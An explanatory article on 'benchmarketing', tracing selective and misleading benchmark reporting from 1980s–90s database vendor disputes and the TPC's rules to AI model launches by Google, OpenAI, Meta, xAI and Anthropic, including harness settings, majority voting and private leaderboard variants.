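# Benchmarketing: selective benchmark reporting, from database vendors to AI model launches

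## What does "benchmarketing" mean, and where did it come from?

Benchmarketing is a pejorative term for marketing that uses benchmark results to suggest more than they show. The word blends "benchmark" and "marketing". It comes from quarrels among computer and database companies, where people were using it by 1993. It has since spread to AI model launches, where companies such as Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI publish test scores.

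A benchmark is a fixed test, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare systems. For a database, the test may be a stream of simulated bank deposits, scored by the number the system completes per second. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, it may be a few hundred maths problems, scored by the share the model answers correctly. The score also depends on the test setup, or harness. For a language model, this means the prompts, the tools it may use, the limits on time and length, the number of retries, and the code that marks the answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the data a model learned from, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

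Benchmarketing is the misleading use of a real benchmark result. Suppose a company's model solved 80 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark. Reporting that score and describing the test setup is ordinary advertising. It becomes benchmarketing if the company hints, for example, that customers will see the same success on their own code, when the test cannot support that claim. Reporting a score for a test the company never ran, or altering the score afterwards, is fabrication. "Benchmaxxing", a newer slang term, means optimising a model for test scores, so it concerns how the model is developed rather than how its results are described. The two often go together, but a company can benchmaxx a model without publicising the score, or oversell the score of a model it never tuned for the test.

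According to Wiktionary's entry *benchmarketing*, the word can also mean copying something another firm does well, such as its customer service, and the two senses appear to have arisen independently.

### TP1, DebitCredit and the founding of the TPC

In the early 1980s, banks were connecting their cash machines to central databases, and shops and petrol stations were starting to automate their sales in the same way. Computer makers competed for this business, and each wanted to prove that its system was the fastest. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is the fullest account of what followed. Shanley was a senior officer of the TPC, the industry body that came to police these speed tests, so this is an insider's history, though a fairly frank one.

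From the mid-1980s, vendors advertised their results on TP1, a test that began inside IBM. TP1 imitated cash-machine transactions but fed them to the computer in a batch, with no network and no customers pausing at a keyboard. This left out much of the work a real system has to do, so the results were high. The test was also loosely defined, and nobody supervised the runs. The trade news outlet Tech Monitor reported that Oracle itself explained how vendors could flatter their figures when it was promoting TP1 results for version 6 of its database. They could do so through the size of the test database, the choice of programming language, the use of several processors, and the treatment of the one-second response limit.

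Jim Gray, a database researcher, tried to fix this in an article in the trade magazine Datamation on 1 April 1985, which he published anonymously with two dozen contributors. His test, DebitCredit, had at its heart one small bank transaction, whose steps DeWitt and Levine (2008), in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, set out. The system reads a message from a teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the records for the teller and the branch, and sends a message back. IBM's TP1 had used the same transaction. Gray's contribution lay mostly in the conditions around it:

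- The test covered the whole system, including the network and the terminals.
- 95 per cent of transactions had to finish in under a second.
- The vendor had to publish the cost of the system along with its speed.
- The database had to grow with the speed claimed. A claim of 100 transactions per second required 10 million customer accounts, and a claim of 1,000 required 100 million.

The last condition stopped vendors from avoiding slow disk access by shrinking the database until it fit in main memory. Computers of the time had 2 to 4 megabytes of main memory.

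Vendors used the name DebitCredit but left out the conditions they disliked. Shanley compares the benchmark's effect on bad practice to Prohibition's effect on drinking. From 1985 to 1988, companies published results on TP1, DebitCredit, or their own interpretations of either, so buyers could not compare them. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, campaigned for a referee, and on 10 August 1988 eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC).

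### TPC-A and a 111-fold improvement

The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, a modified version of DebitCredit, in November 1989. The new response rule required 90 per cent of transactions to take less than two seconds. Testers had to emulate ten terminals for each transaction per second and include the cost of those terminals in the price. The council also added tests to check that a system kept its data correct, and it required a Full Disclosure Report, a public document with all the data from the test.

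The first TPC-A result, in July 1990, was 33 transactions per second, at $25,500 for each transaction per second of capacity. The highest ever was 3,692, at $4,873. The top speed had risen about 111-fold in a few years, and the price had fallen to about a fifth. Shanley says the real performance of such systems had not risen as much. He attributes the increase to four causes. Companies had rushed out their first results for bragging rights, on barely tuned systems, so the starting point was too low. Hardware and software did get faster. Vendors used the benchmark to find and fix faults that slowed their products. They also learned from one another how best to run the test.

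Only two of those four, the faster products and the repaired faults, could help a customer. Shanley does not say how much each contributed, and he points out that comparing peak results exaggerates the trend. A rough estimate of the real improvement comes from Hal Berenson, who worked at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the maker of a rival database. In a post to an internet discussion group, *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, Berenson (1993) credited TPC-A and its sibling TPC-B with about a tenfold improvement in several parts of database software since 1987. That estimate excludes gains from faster hardware, so it does not show that the remaining factor of eleven was illusory. But Berenson thought both tests had outlived their usefulness. He argued that vendors eventually "crack" a benchmark by tuning their systems until the scores no longer reveal differences that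 matter to users, or no longer predict how a customer's own programs will run.

DeWitt and Levine recall that Gray knew as early as 1985 that buyers who repeated the test never reached the vendor's speed. The buyers could not tell whether vendors were running special versions of their products or had better engineers to tune them.

By the spring of 1991 dozens of companies had TPC results, and several built aggressive advertising campaigns on them. The council had wanted companies to advertise objective results, but it had not foreseen how far their claims would go beyond the tests. Shanley calls this gap between result and claim benchmarketing. In June 1991 the council adopted a Fair Use policy, which required publicity to be accurate, suitably complete, and consistent with the integrity of the results. The council could order retractions and levy fines. Shanley concludes that the policy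 mostly stopped companies from claiming TPC results they did not have. In 1998 journalists, analysts and users still felt that the council had not done enough about the subtler cases.

### Oracle's discrete transactions

The best-known of these disputes began in June 1992, when Oracle announced version 7 of its database along with much higher TPC scores. Two months later, *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (Levine, 1992) pointed to a new option in the software. Charles Levine, who later wrote with DeWitt, was then working for Tandem Computers, one of Oracle's rivals.

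Oracle's database normally kept the old version of a record when a transaction changed it, so a long-running query could keep reading a consistent picture of the data while updates continued. A discrete transaction instead held all its changes until the end, wrote them together, and kept no old versions. This saved a good deal of work but brought many restrictions. A discrete transaction could not read its own changes, because they were not yet in the database, and it failed if it touched the same row twice. It also could not span several databases. A long query would abort with an error if it reached a record that a discrete transaction had just changed, so customers lost one of Oracle's main selling points.

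None of this mattered much for the small bank transaction in TPC-A and TPC-B, which changed each record once and did not run alongside long queries. Levine reported that Oracle's TPC-B score on one DEC machine rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second between versions 6 and 7. He did not attribute the whole increase to the new option, since Oracle had also improved the software internally and changed how the test program looked up accounts. A few days later, Devine (1992) wrote in *Re: Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* that Oracle had probably kept to the letter of the rules and broken their spirit, a verdict most critics would repeat.

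The argument reached the press in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, published a report on it. According to Tech Monitor's summary, discrete transactions kept just enough of the database's safeguards to pass TPC-A, and few if any customers could use the option in a working application. Standish concluded that Oracle had built it solely for the benchmark. The trade term for this is a "benchmark special", a product feature or version whose main purpose is to raise a benchmark score, with no matching gain in ordinary use.

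Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, which mentioned neither benchmark specials nor a "spirit", and that independent auditors had passed its results, a claim its defenders repeated online. It also said the option suited customers who specialised in high-volume transactions. It accused Standish of defamation and trade libel. Tech Monitor reported a rumour that Tandem was backing Standish financially, and noted that Tandem, too, wanted the council to review its policies.

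Berenson, whose employer competed with Oracle, accepted that the results were valid. He wrote that several parties had searched for a violation and that the council had rejected the only challenge. He also doubted that a ban on specials could work, because every database has tuning features that help only some customers. It was unclear whether a vendor would have to produce a customer who used the feature, or how many would be enough. He objected to discrete transactions because they were so unlike the rest of Oracle's product that an Oracle customer would hardly ever want them. Years later, in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), he wrote more bluntly that DEC had been unable to think of any real application for the option and had therefore pushed hard for the ban. DEC also built features with the TPC tests in mind, he wrote, but only if some class of real applications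 could use them.

The council never ruled on whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. Instead, in September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits any product or pricing whose "primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" with no corresponding use in the real world. The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the clause and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994. This is evidence against Oracle but not proof, since the two benchmarks were close to retirement and new tests would have cost money. Much of the argument that the option was useless also came from Oracle's competitors.

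The council's other reform, from late 1993, required a TPC-certified auditor to approve every result before the vendor could submit or publicise it. Until then, the council had only recommended an independent audit, and rivals usually found faults by reading a disclosure report after the advertisements had run.

### What the new rules left open

An audit can establish that a vendor ran the test properly, but it doesn't cover results the vendor keeps to itself. Shanley admitted to Computer Business Review in about 1996 that vendors chose which results to publish. The council had discussed forcing them to publish the bad ones, but nobody had found a way to do it. A single publishable result could cost more than $1 million. Sequent, a maker of Unix computers, was spending around $6 million a year on benchmarks, and its head of performance evaluation, Tim Witham, said there was still scope for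 "creative warping".

Clause 0.2 was also hard to apply in borderline cases, much as Berenson had predicted. Computer Business Review reported that Oracle added a "concurrency" option to release 7.3 of its database purely to meet the conditions of TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A. Most customers did not use it. Adding a feature to satisfy a test's rules is not quite the same as inflating a score, but the difference would be hard to explain to a customer who had bought the database because of that score.

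*Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009) announced on 29 September that the council had fined Oracle and ordered it to take corrective action over an advertisement in the Wall Street Journal and another publication. The council's rules require claims based on its benchmarks to be supported by official, public results, and Oracle's claim was not. A TPC spokesman told the trade magazine eWEEK, in *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*, that the council had fined companies before but had never publicized it. For two decades after the council's founding, then, buyers misled by benchmarketing were not told about the penalties.

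Buyers could not easily check for themselves, either. In 1983 Dina Bitton, David DeWitt and Carolyn Turbyfill, at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison of named database products in which Oracle did badly. On joins without an index, a common and demanding operation, its times were above 300, while those of two versions of a competitor, Ingres, were between 1.8 and 10.2. According to DeWitt, writing with Levine, the Wisconsin benchmark led every database vendor except IBM to add a licence clause forbidding benchmarking, known in the industry as a "DeWitt clause". *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats hearsay ("it's said") that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, tried to have DeWitt dismissed and then refused to hire Wisconsin graduates. The same essay quotes licences in which Oracle and Microsoft forbid customers to disclose benchmark results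 without permission, while IBM allows it if the customer publishes the full method. With such clauses in force, DeWitt and Levine observe, the TPC had to rely on results from the vendors themselves.

### The word in print, and its move to AI

Nobody seems to have recorded who coined "benchmarketing". The earliest dated use in print found so far is from 1993, five years before Shanley's history. It appears in the epigraph to *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, a chapter on processor tests by Kaivalya Dixit of IBM, in the second edition of a handbook that Gray edited. The epigraph likens the reputation of "current benchmarketing claims" to that of politicians' election promises. Dixit does not explain the word, so readers in the trade presumably knew it already. Shanley likewise treats it as a name that had stuck "over the years". Computer Business Review used "benchmarketeering" instead.

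After that, the word appears regularly among hardware people. Turner (1999) gave IBM's technical staff a talk called *Benchmarketing* on the strengths and weaknesses of industry tests. Colwell (2003), while working at Intel, used the word in the title of an article, *Benchmarketing competition*, in the IEEE's magazine *Computer*. During a dispute between two chip makers, the newsletter Microprocessor Report remarked that people often derided benchmarking as "benchmarketing".

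The word reached AI through informal talk. People who build tests for language models use it in online discussions of their work, sometimes adding in defence that most of their colleagues sincerely want good benchmarks and find them very hard to make. Many critics of AI companies make the same charge without using the word. In the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Benchmark*, a teacher of a course on writing and AI describes students discussing whether companies might be "cheating on the tests" by loading the questions into their models beforehand, which the teacher calls contamination. The worry that follows, that firms seeking customers and investment may be greatly exaggerating their progress, would have been familiar to readers of database advertisements in 1991.

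## How can accurate scores make an AI model look better than it is?

A company can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which tests to report, which rivals to compare its model with, and what settings to give each model. It can do this without tuning its model for the test or seeing the questions in advance. Database vendors had to file a full disclosure report with the TPC, but AI companies largely decide for themselves how much to explain.

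### Which tests to show

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each beats the other on about half of all tests. If both companies run 20 tests, each will have about ten wins. Either company can publish only its wins, making its model appear better on every test.

Companies can choose from many tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 per cent) appeared in just one release. The most frequent, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases they analysed. The fifteenth most frequent appeared in 16 per cent. Someone comparing two models from their announcements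 may find few tests in common.

Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Developers labelled the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7 per cent of the releases that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Developers also kept using a test after faults in it were reported. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of that test's appearances in the announcements came after the report.

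These findings are consistent with cherry-picking but don't prove it. The sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests from chatbots. Developers also drop old tests as models master them. More importantly, Baack and colleagues read announcements but not the longer technical documents, so they cannot tell which results a company withheld, and proving cherry-picking would require knowing that. The TPC never found a way to make database vendors publish their bad results either.

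Outsiders can sometimes spot a suspicious gap in the benchmarks a company reports. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (July 2024), Chan, a researcher who works on testing AI models, noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for its Claude 3 models. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four, but had no way of knowing.

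### Which rivals to show

Anthropic's own announcement compared Claude 3 Opus with old GPT-4 scores, from that model's launch in March 2023. On HumanEval, a programming test, for instance, it reported 84.9 per cent for Opus and 67 per cent for GPT-4. By the time Claude 3 came out, OpenAI was offering improved versions under the name GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

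Anthropic did add a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan thought the choice of figures was reasonable, since companies keep changing the model behind a name and seldom publish a full set of new scores. From personal use, Chan agreed that Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time, but the old figures had made its lead look large.

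A company's previous model can also serve as the weak rival. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a test of whether models can exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5 per cent. According to a footnote, Sol's score was artificially low because of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face. At similar settings, with the limits interfering less, Sol scored 11.5 per cent, which makes Astra's improvement about threefold rather than sevenfold.

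### Which settings to use

In December 2023 Google's chief executive said that the company's new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. He called Gemini Ultra "the first model to outperform human experts" on the test, as quoted in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*. Google's launch chart listed GPT-4 at 86.4 per cent.

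The two models had not taken the test in the same way. GPT-4 saw five sample questions with their answers and then answered each new question once. Gemini wrote out 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, Google scored the answer they agreed on. If not, it fell back on the answer the model thought likeliest without any written reasoning. Google's technical report on Gemini gave scores for both models under both methods:

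| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini scored 2.7 points above GPT-4 by one method and 2.7 points below it by the other. The chart showed Gemini's higher score and GPT-4's lower one. It labelled the methods in terms few people outside the field would understand, and only readers of the report could see that the ranking depended on the method.

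OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o a few months later, on a smaller scale. It reported a score of 88.7 per cent on MMLU, with the model reasoning in writing before answering, while the rival models in the chart had answered directly. According to Chan, GPT-4o scored 87.2 per cent when it also answered directly, which cuts its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the written reasoning but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't used it.

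Google's 32 chains were a variant of majority voting, in which testers sample many answers to one question and score only the most common. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question on a test correctly, and its attempts are independent, it will score about 60 per cent with single attempts. In 64 attempts at a question, it will give the right answer about 38 times on average, usually within about four of that. An outright majority needs only 33, so voting would raise the same model's score to about 93 per cent.

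The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered, as they often are when the answer is a number. But voting can also hurt if the model often repeats the same mistake. If it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent, the right answer wins a majority of 64 votes only about 4 per cent of the time. A high score from voting is therefore evidence that the model's most frequent answers tend to be correct. However, the score is for a service that costs 64 times as much to run and only works where a computer can easily tell whether two answers are the same.

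This became a public quarrel in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3. Its chart for AIME 2025 showed Grok 3 at 93.3 per cent, or 28 of the 30 problems, with a majority vote over 64 answers. The chart showed only a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was ahead of Grok 3 on that measure. OpenAI employees complained, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts itself. OpenAI had shown voting scores for some of its models and not for others, but in charts that compared its own models with one another. Babuschkin's reply showed that the practice was common, but he gave no reason for leaving out the OpenAI model's voting score.

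Google has since moved away from the method in its headline results. Its *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methods document for Gemini 3.5 Flash, specifies single attempts without majority voting.

### Four launches in one week

More recent tests involve agents, which are models that work through a long task by running programs and editing files. The test setup matters even more here, because it also determines what the model remembers from one step to the next. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) points out that the developers of SWE-agent, a program for running models on coding tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

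Marie was writing in early September 2026, at the end of a week in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all launched models. All four reported scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

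Marie warns that the four scores do not come from one controlled experiment. The companies' methods support that warning, although parts of the comparison are fairly sound. By Marie's account, Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard run by the company Datacurve. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) adds that Datacurve runs every model with the same simple agent program, mini-swe-agent, and that Meta did the same with its own model, so Meta's comparison was fairly close to like for like. But Meta ran the test itself, and on 4 September the leaderboard did not yet include Muse Spark 1.3. Meta also used the model's "max" reasoning setting, which customers could not yet buy.

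Anthropic's figure fits least well. Anthropic reported 67.4 per cent for Fable 5.1 in its own documentation, which is lower than the 74 per cent that the leaderboard gave Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Fable 5.1 may be worse at these tasks, or Anthropic's setup may have been harder than the leaderboard's.

The other three are too close to rank. One task is worth about 0.9 points, so Meta's lead over Opus 5 is between one and two tasks. A single pass through 113 tasks, at a success rate of 75 per cent, has a standard error of about four points. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* nevertheless said that its model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. In the launch table, reproduced by the AI software company Vellum, Gemini was 0.3 points behind Opus 5 and one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering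 to date", but its table left out Muse Spark, the only model with a higher published DeepSWE score than Astra. The "max" setting was not on the market, which could excuse the omission, but OpenAI did not give that reason.

OpenAI was fairly candid in its selection of results, which included some that hurt its case. Astra scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, well below Fable 5.1's 65.0. On a general "Intelligence Index" from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2, below all three Anthropic models in the table. Yet the same page opens with a misleading slogan that calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

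### Copied scores and conflicting scores

Many of the rival figures in these tables came from other companies' tables. Marie noticed that OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam repeats Anthropic's scores for three Claude models exactly, and that its DeepSWE score for Fable 5.1 is also Anthropic's. Marie also lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, as a copied row, but two of the four figures Marie gives differ from those on OpenAI's page. OpenAI seems to have mixed its sources in the row for scientific work at the command line. Its 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's announcement, while its 30.0 for Opus 5 matches the public leaderboard rather than Anthropic's 29.0, according to the figures that Vellum collected.

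A one-point difference like that is harmless. The scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, differ by much more:

| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | Published by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4% | Anthropic, then Google | Anthropic's modified tasks and grading |
| 70.2% | OpenAI | Official settings, tasks that need no internet |
| 68.3% | Meta | Credit for partly finished tasks |
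| 31.4% | Meta | Credit only for finished tasks |

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used results reproduced by the benchmark's creators instead of Anthropic's modified version. That choice is defensible, but it decided the winner, because Astra's 72.6 per cent beat the reproduced score of 70.2 and would have lost to Anthropic's 75.4. The scoring rule also decided the winner in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, where Meta, to its credit, reported results under two rules. Opus 5 beat Muse Spark by 68.3 to 66.9 with partial credit, but Muse Spark won by 32.0 to 31.4 when only finished tasks counted.

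Companies' reported scores for the same model differed most on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave Opus 5 26.9 per cent, while Meta gave it 50.3. Someone who compared Muse Spark's 49.6 in Meta's table with Astra's 41.4 in OpenAI's would conclude that Muse Spark was well ahead. But Meta's score for Opus 5 is almost twice OpenAI's, so the two companies almost certainly ran the test differently. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, tools, limits or scoring.

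Companies that run rivals' models themselves can also produce unfair comparisons. A company knows its own model best, and may test a competitor's with unsuitable prompts or too little time, whether by accident or not. Marie thinks it can be better to quote a published score, provided the company names the source and the test conditions match. Meta gave rivals further protection for the first Muse Spark. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta compared each rival's self-reported score with the result of its own run and used the higher one. (For coding and agent tests, it relied on self-reported scores where it could.) But using the higher score doesn't make two different setups comparable. Marie objects mainly to the unequal effort, since a new model may get the latest setup and a careful search for the best settings, while its competitors are represented by scores published months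 before.

### Does a footnote settle the matter?

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the definition of benchmarketing because the companies disclosed the difference in settings. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by playing. The score depends on whether the model finishes and how few actions it needs compared with people, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives every model the same minimal setup.

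In July 2026 OpenAI argued that this setup was unfair to its models. According to Noqta, the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so a model could see that it had moved a purple block but not why. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed about 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

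About five weeks later, the GPT-6 Astra launch table showed Astra at 99.9 per cent, Opus 5 at 30.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8. Astra was tested with OpenAI's setup, and the other two with ARC Prize's. A footnote described Astra's setup but, much like the GPT-4o caption of 2024, didn't mention that the other models had used a different one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. ARC Prize had published both Astra scores on launch day.

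In *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News discussion started by kibae, a co-author of OpenAI's July post accepted part of the criticism. The co-author wrote that the comparison with Sol was not like for like because OpenAI lacked the data, and that Sol would probably score about 30 per cent with the new settings. Astra beats Sol easily on either setup, by 62.7 to 7.8 or by 99.9 to about 30, but the table compared Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is less certain, because Strands Agents, the developers of an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95 per cent for Opus 5 with their own setup.

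OpenAI has a decent argument for its settings. They are the defaults in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so they may predict customers' experience better than the standard setup does. In contrast, hardly any customer could use Oracle's discrete transactions. But by the same reasoning, rivals such as Opus 5 should also be tested with their normal working memory.

ARC Prize published Astra's scores of 99.9 and 62.7 per cent together and named the setups, which is not benchmarketing because readers can see that 37.2 points depended on the setup. OpenAI put the 99.9 in a column beside rivals' standard scores. Even with a footnote, this is benchmarketing, because readers are led to compare results from tests that are not comparable.

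## What happened when companies tuned a model for a leaderboard or had access to a test?

In the disputes described so far, critics objected to the results a company showed or the settings it used. Two other cases raised doubts about the model tested or the test itself. In April 2025 Meta advertised a leaderboard score from a version of its model that the public could not download. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record on a mathematics benchmark that it had paid for and had access to.

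### Llama 4 Maverick

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a leaderboard that began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, excluding ties, and a model 10 points ahead about 51 per cent. Visitors write their own prompts, so a company can't simply memorise the questions, but it can learn what voters like.

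On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models for anyone to download, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score put that version second on the leaderboard. Meta thus disclosed that the score came from a different version, but it did not explain how the two differed, and it used the score to promote the one people could download.

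Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed worse elsewhere than on the Arena. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the statement on 8 April. The model's answers in the contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

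The released Maverick was better than its fall from second to 32nd suggests, though it was not the second-best model in the world. The Decoder pointed out that many models' scores were nearly equal, and that older systems ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Artificial Analysis put Maverick slightly ahead of that Claude model on its Intelligence Index. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when Meta released it.

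The reason voters favored the experimental version is less clear. The Arena's optional "style control" setting adjusts scores for length and formatting, and with it on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Either voters liked something else about it, such as its tone or content, or the adjustment did not fully remove the effect of style.

Some people also accused Meta of training its models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality to services that had not yet set up the new models properly. That may explain some of the early complaints, but not the Arena result, since LMArena had confirmed that there were two versions.

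Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, soon described the tuning himself in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel mentioned that the released Maverick was by then 35th on the Arena, Zuckerberg answered that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. He called many benchmarks easy to game and said that optimising too much for them had led Meta astray, because it had not produced the chatbot that Meta's own users liked best. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to belittle a leaderboard on which his product was doing badly, but he was still admitting that a score his company had advertised a few weeks earlier was a poor guide to what users wanted.

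The harshest comment from inside Meta came from Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as "admitted manipulation", which is too strong. By his own account, LeCun had hardly been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to found a company based on a rival approach. His remark also adds little to what LMArena had established in April 2025, and it does not support the accusation about training on test questions.

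The experimental Maverick comes close to being a benchmark special, like Oracle's discrete transactions. It may not fully qualify, because Meta may have built this chattier version partly for its own apps. But Meta did not offer it for download, so its score of 1417 was irrelevant to anyone deciding whether to download Maverick. Oracle, by contrast, sold its customers the feature that had earned the score.

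### Twenty-seven private variants

Late that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers combined records of 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing under false names, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site and examined the models' answers about their identity.

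*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. The authors disclosed this, and wrote that they began the study after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests. LMArena's published reply did not dispute the count of 27 private variants, which shows that Meta could choose a high scorer. The authors had no access to the variants' scores, so the count does not show how much Meta gained by doing so. The abstract of the conference version attributes the 27 variants to an unnamed provider whose public model took second place.

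Testing many variants and publishing only the best score makes a model look better than it is, even if the variants are identical. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some will be too high by chance. Suppose that 27 variants all deserve a score of 1,400, and that the errors in their measured scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,420 on average, with the extra 20 points due entirely to luck.

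The size of the effect depends mainly on the number of votes. For closely matched models, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points at roughly 1,200 votes per variant. With 3,000 votes it falls to a little over 6, and the best of 27 variants will score about 13 points too high. If the site then collects another 3,000 votes on the winner and counts all 6,000 together, the expected error halves, because the new votes were not used to pick the winner.

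Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself. They secretly entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is unremarkable. If the margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, noise alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about three times in a hundred, so the two versions of the larger model probably did differ in their appeal to voters.

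### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points. Its own simulation showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes came in. The arithmetic above predicts a similar gain of about 14 points for the best of 50. An 11-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent only from 50 to about 52 per cent, although it could move the model up several places where scores are close together.

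The evidence for the 100-point figure is weak. Singh and colleagues report a gain of 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes LMArena's case, points out that such numbers depend entirely on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers chose. A 100-point gain from ten normally distributed scores would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise would produce after thousands of votes.

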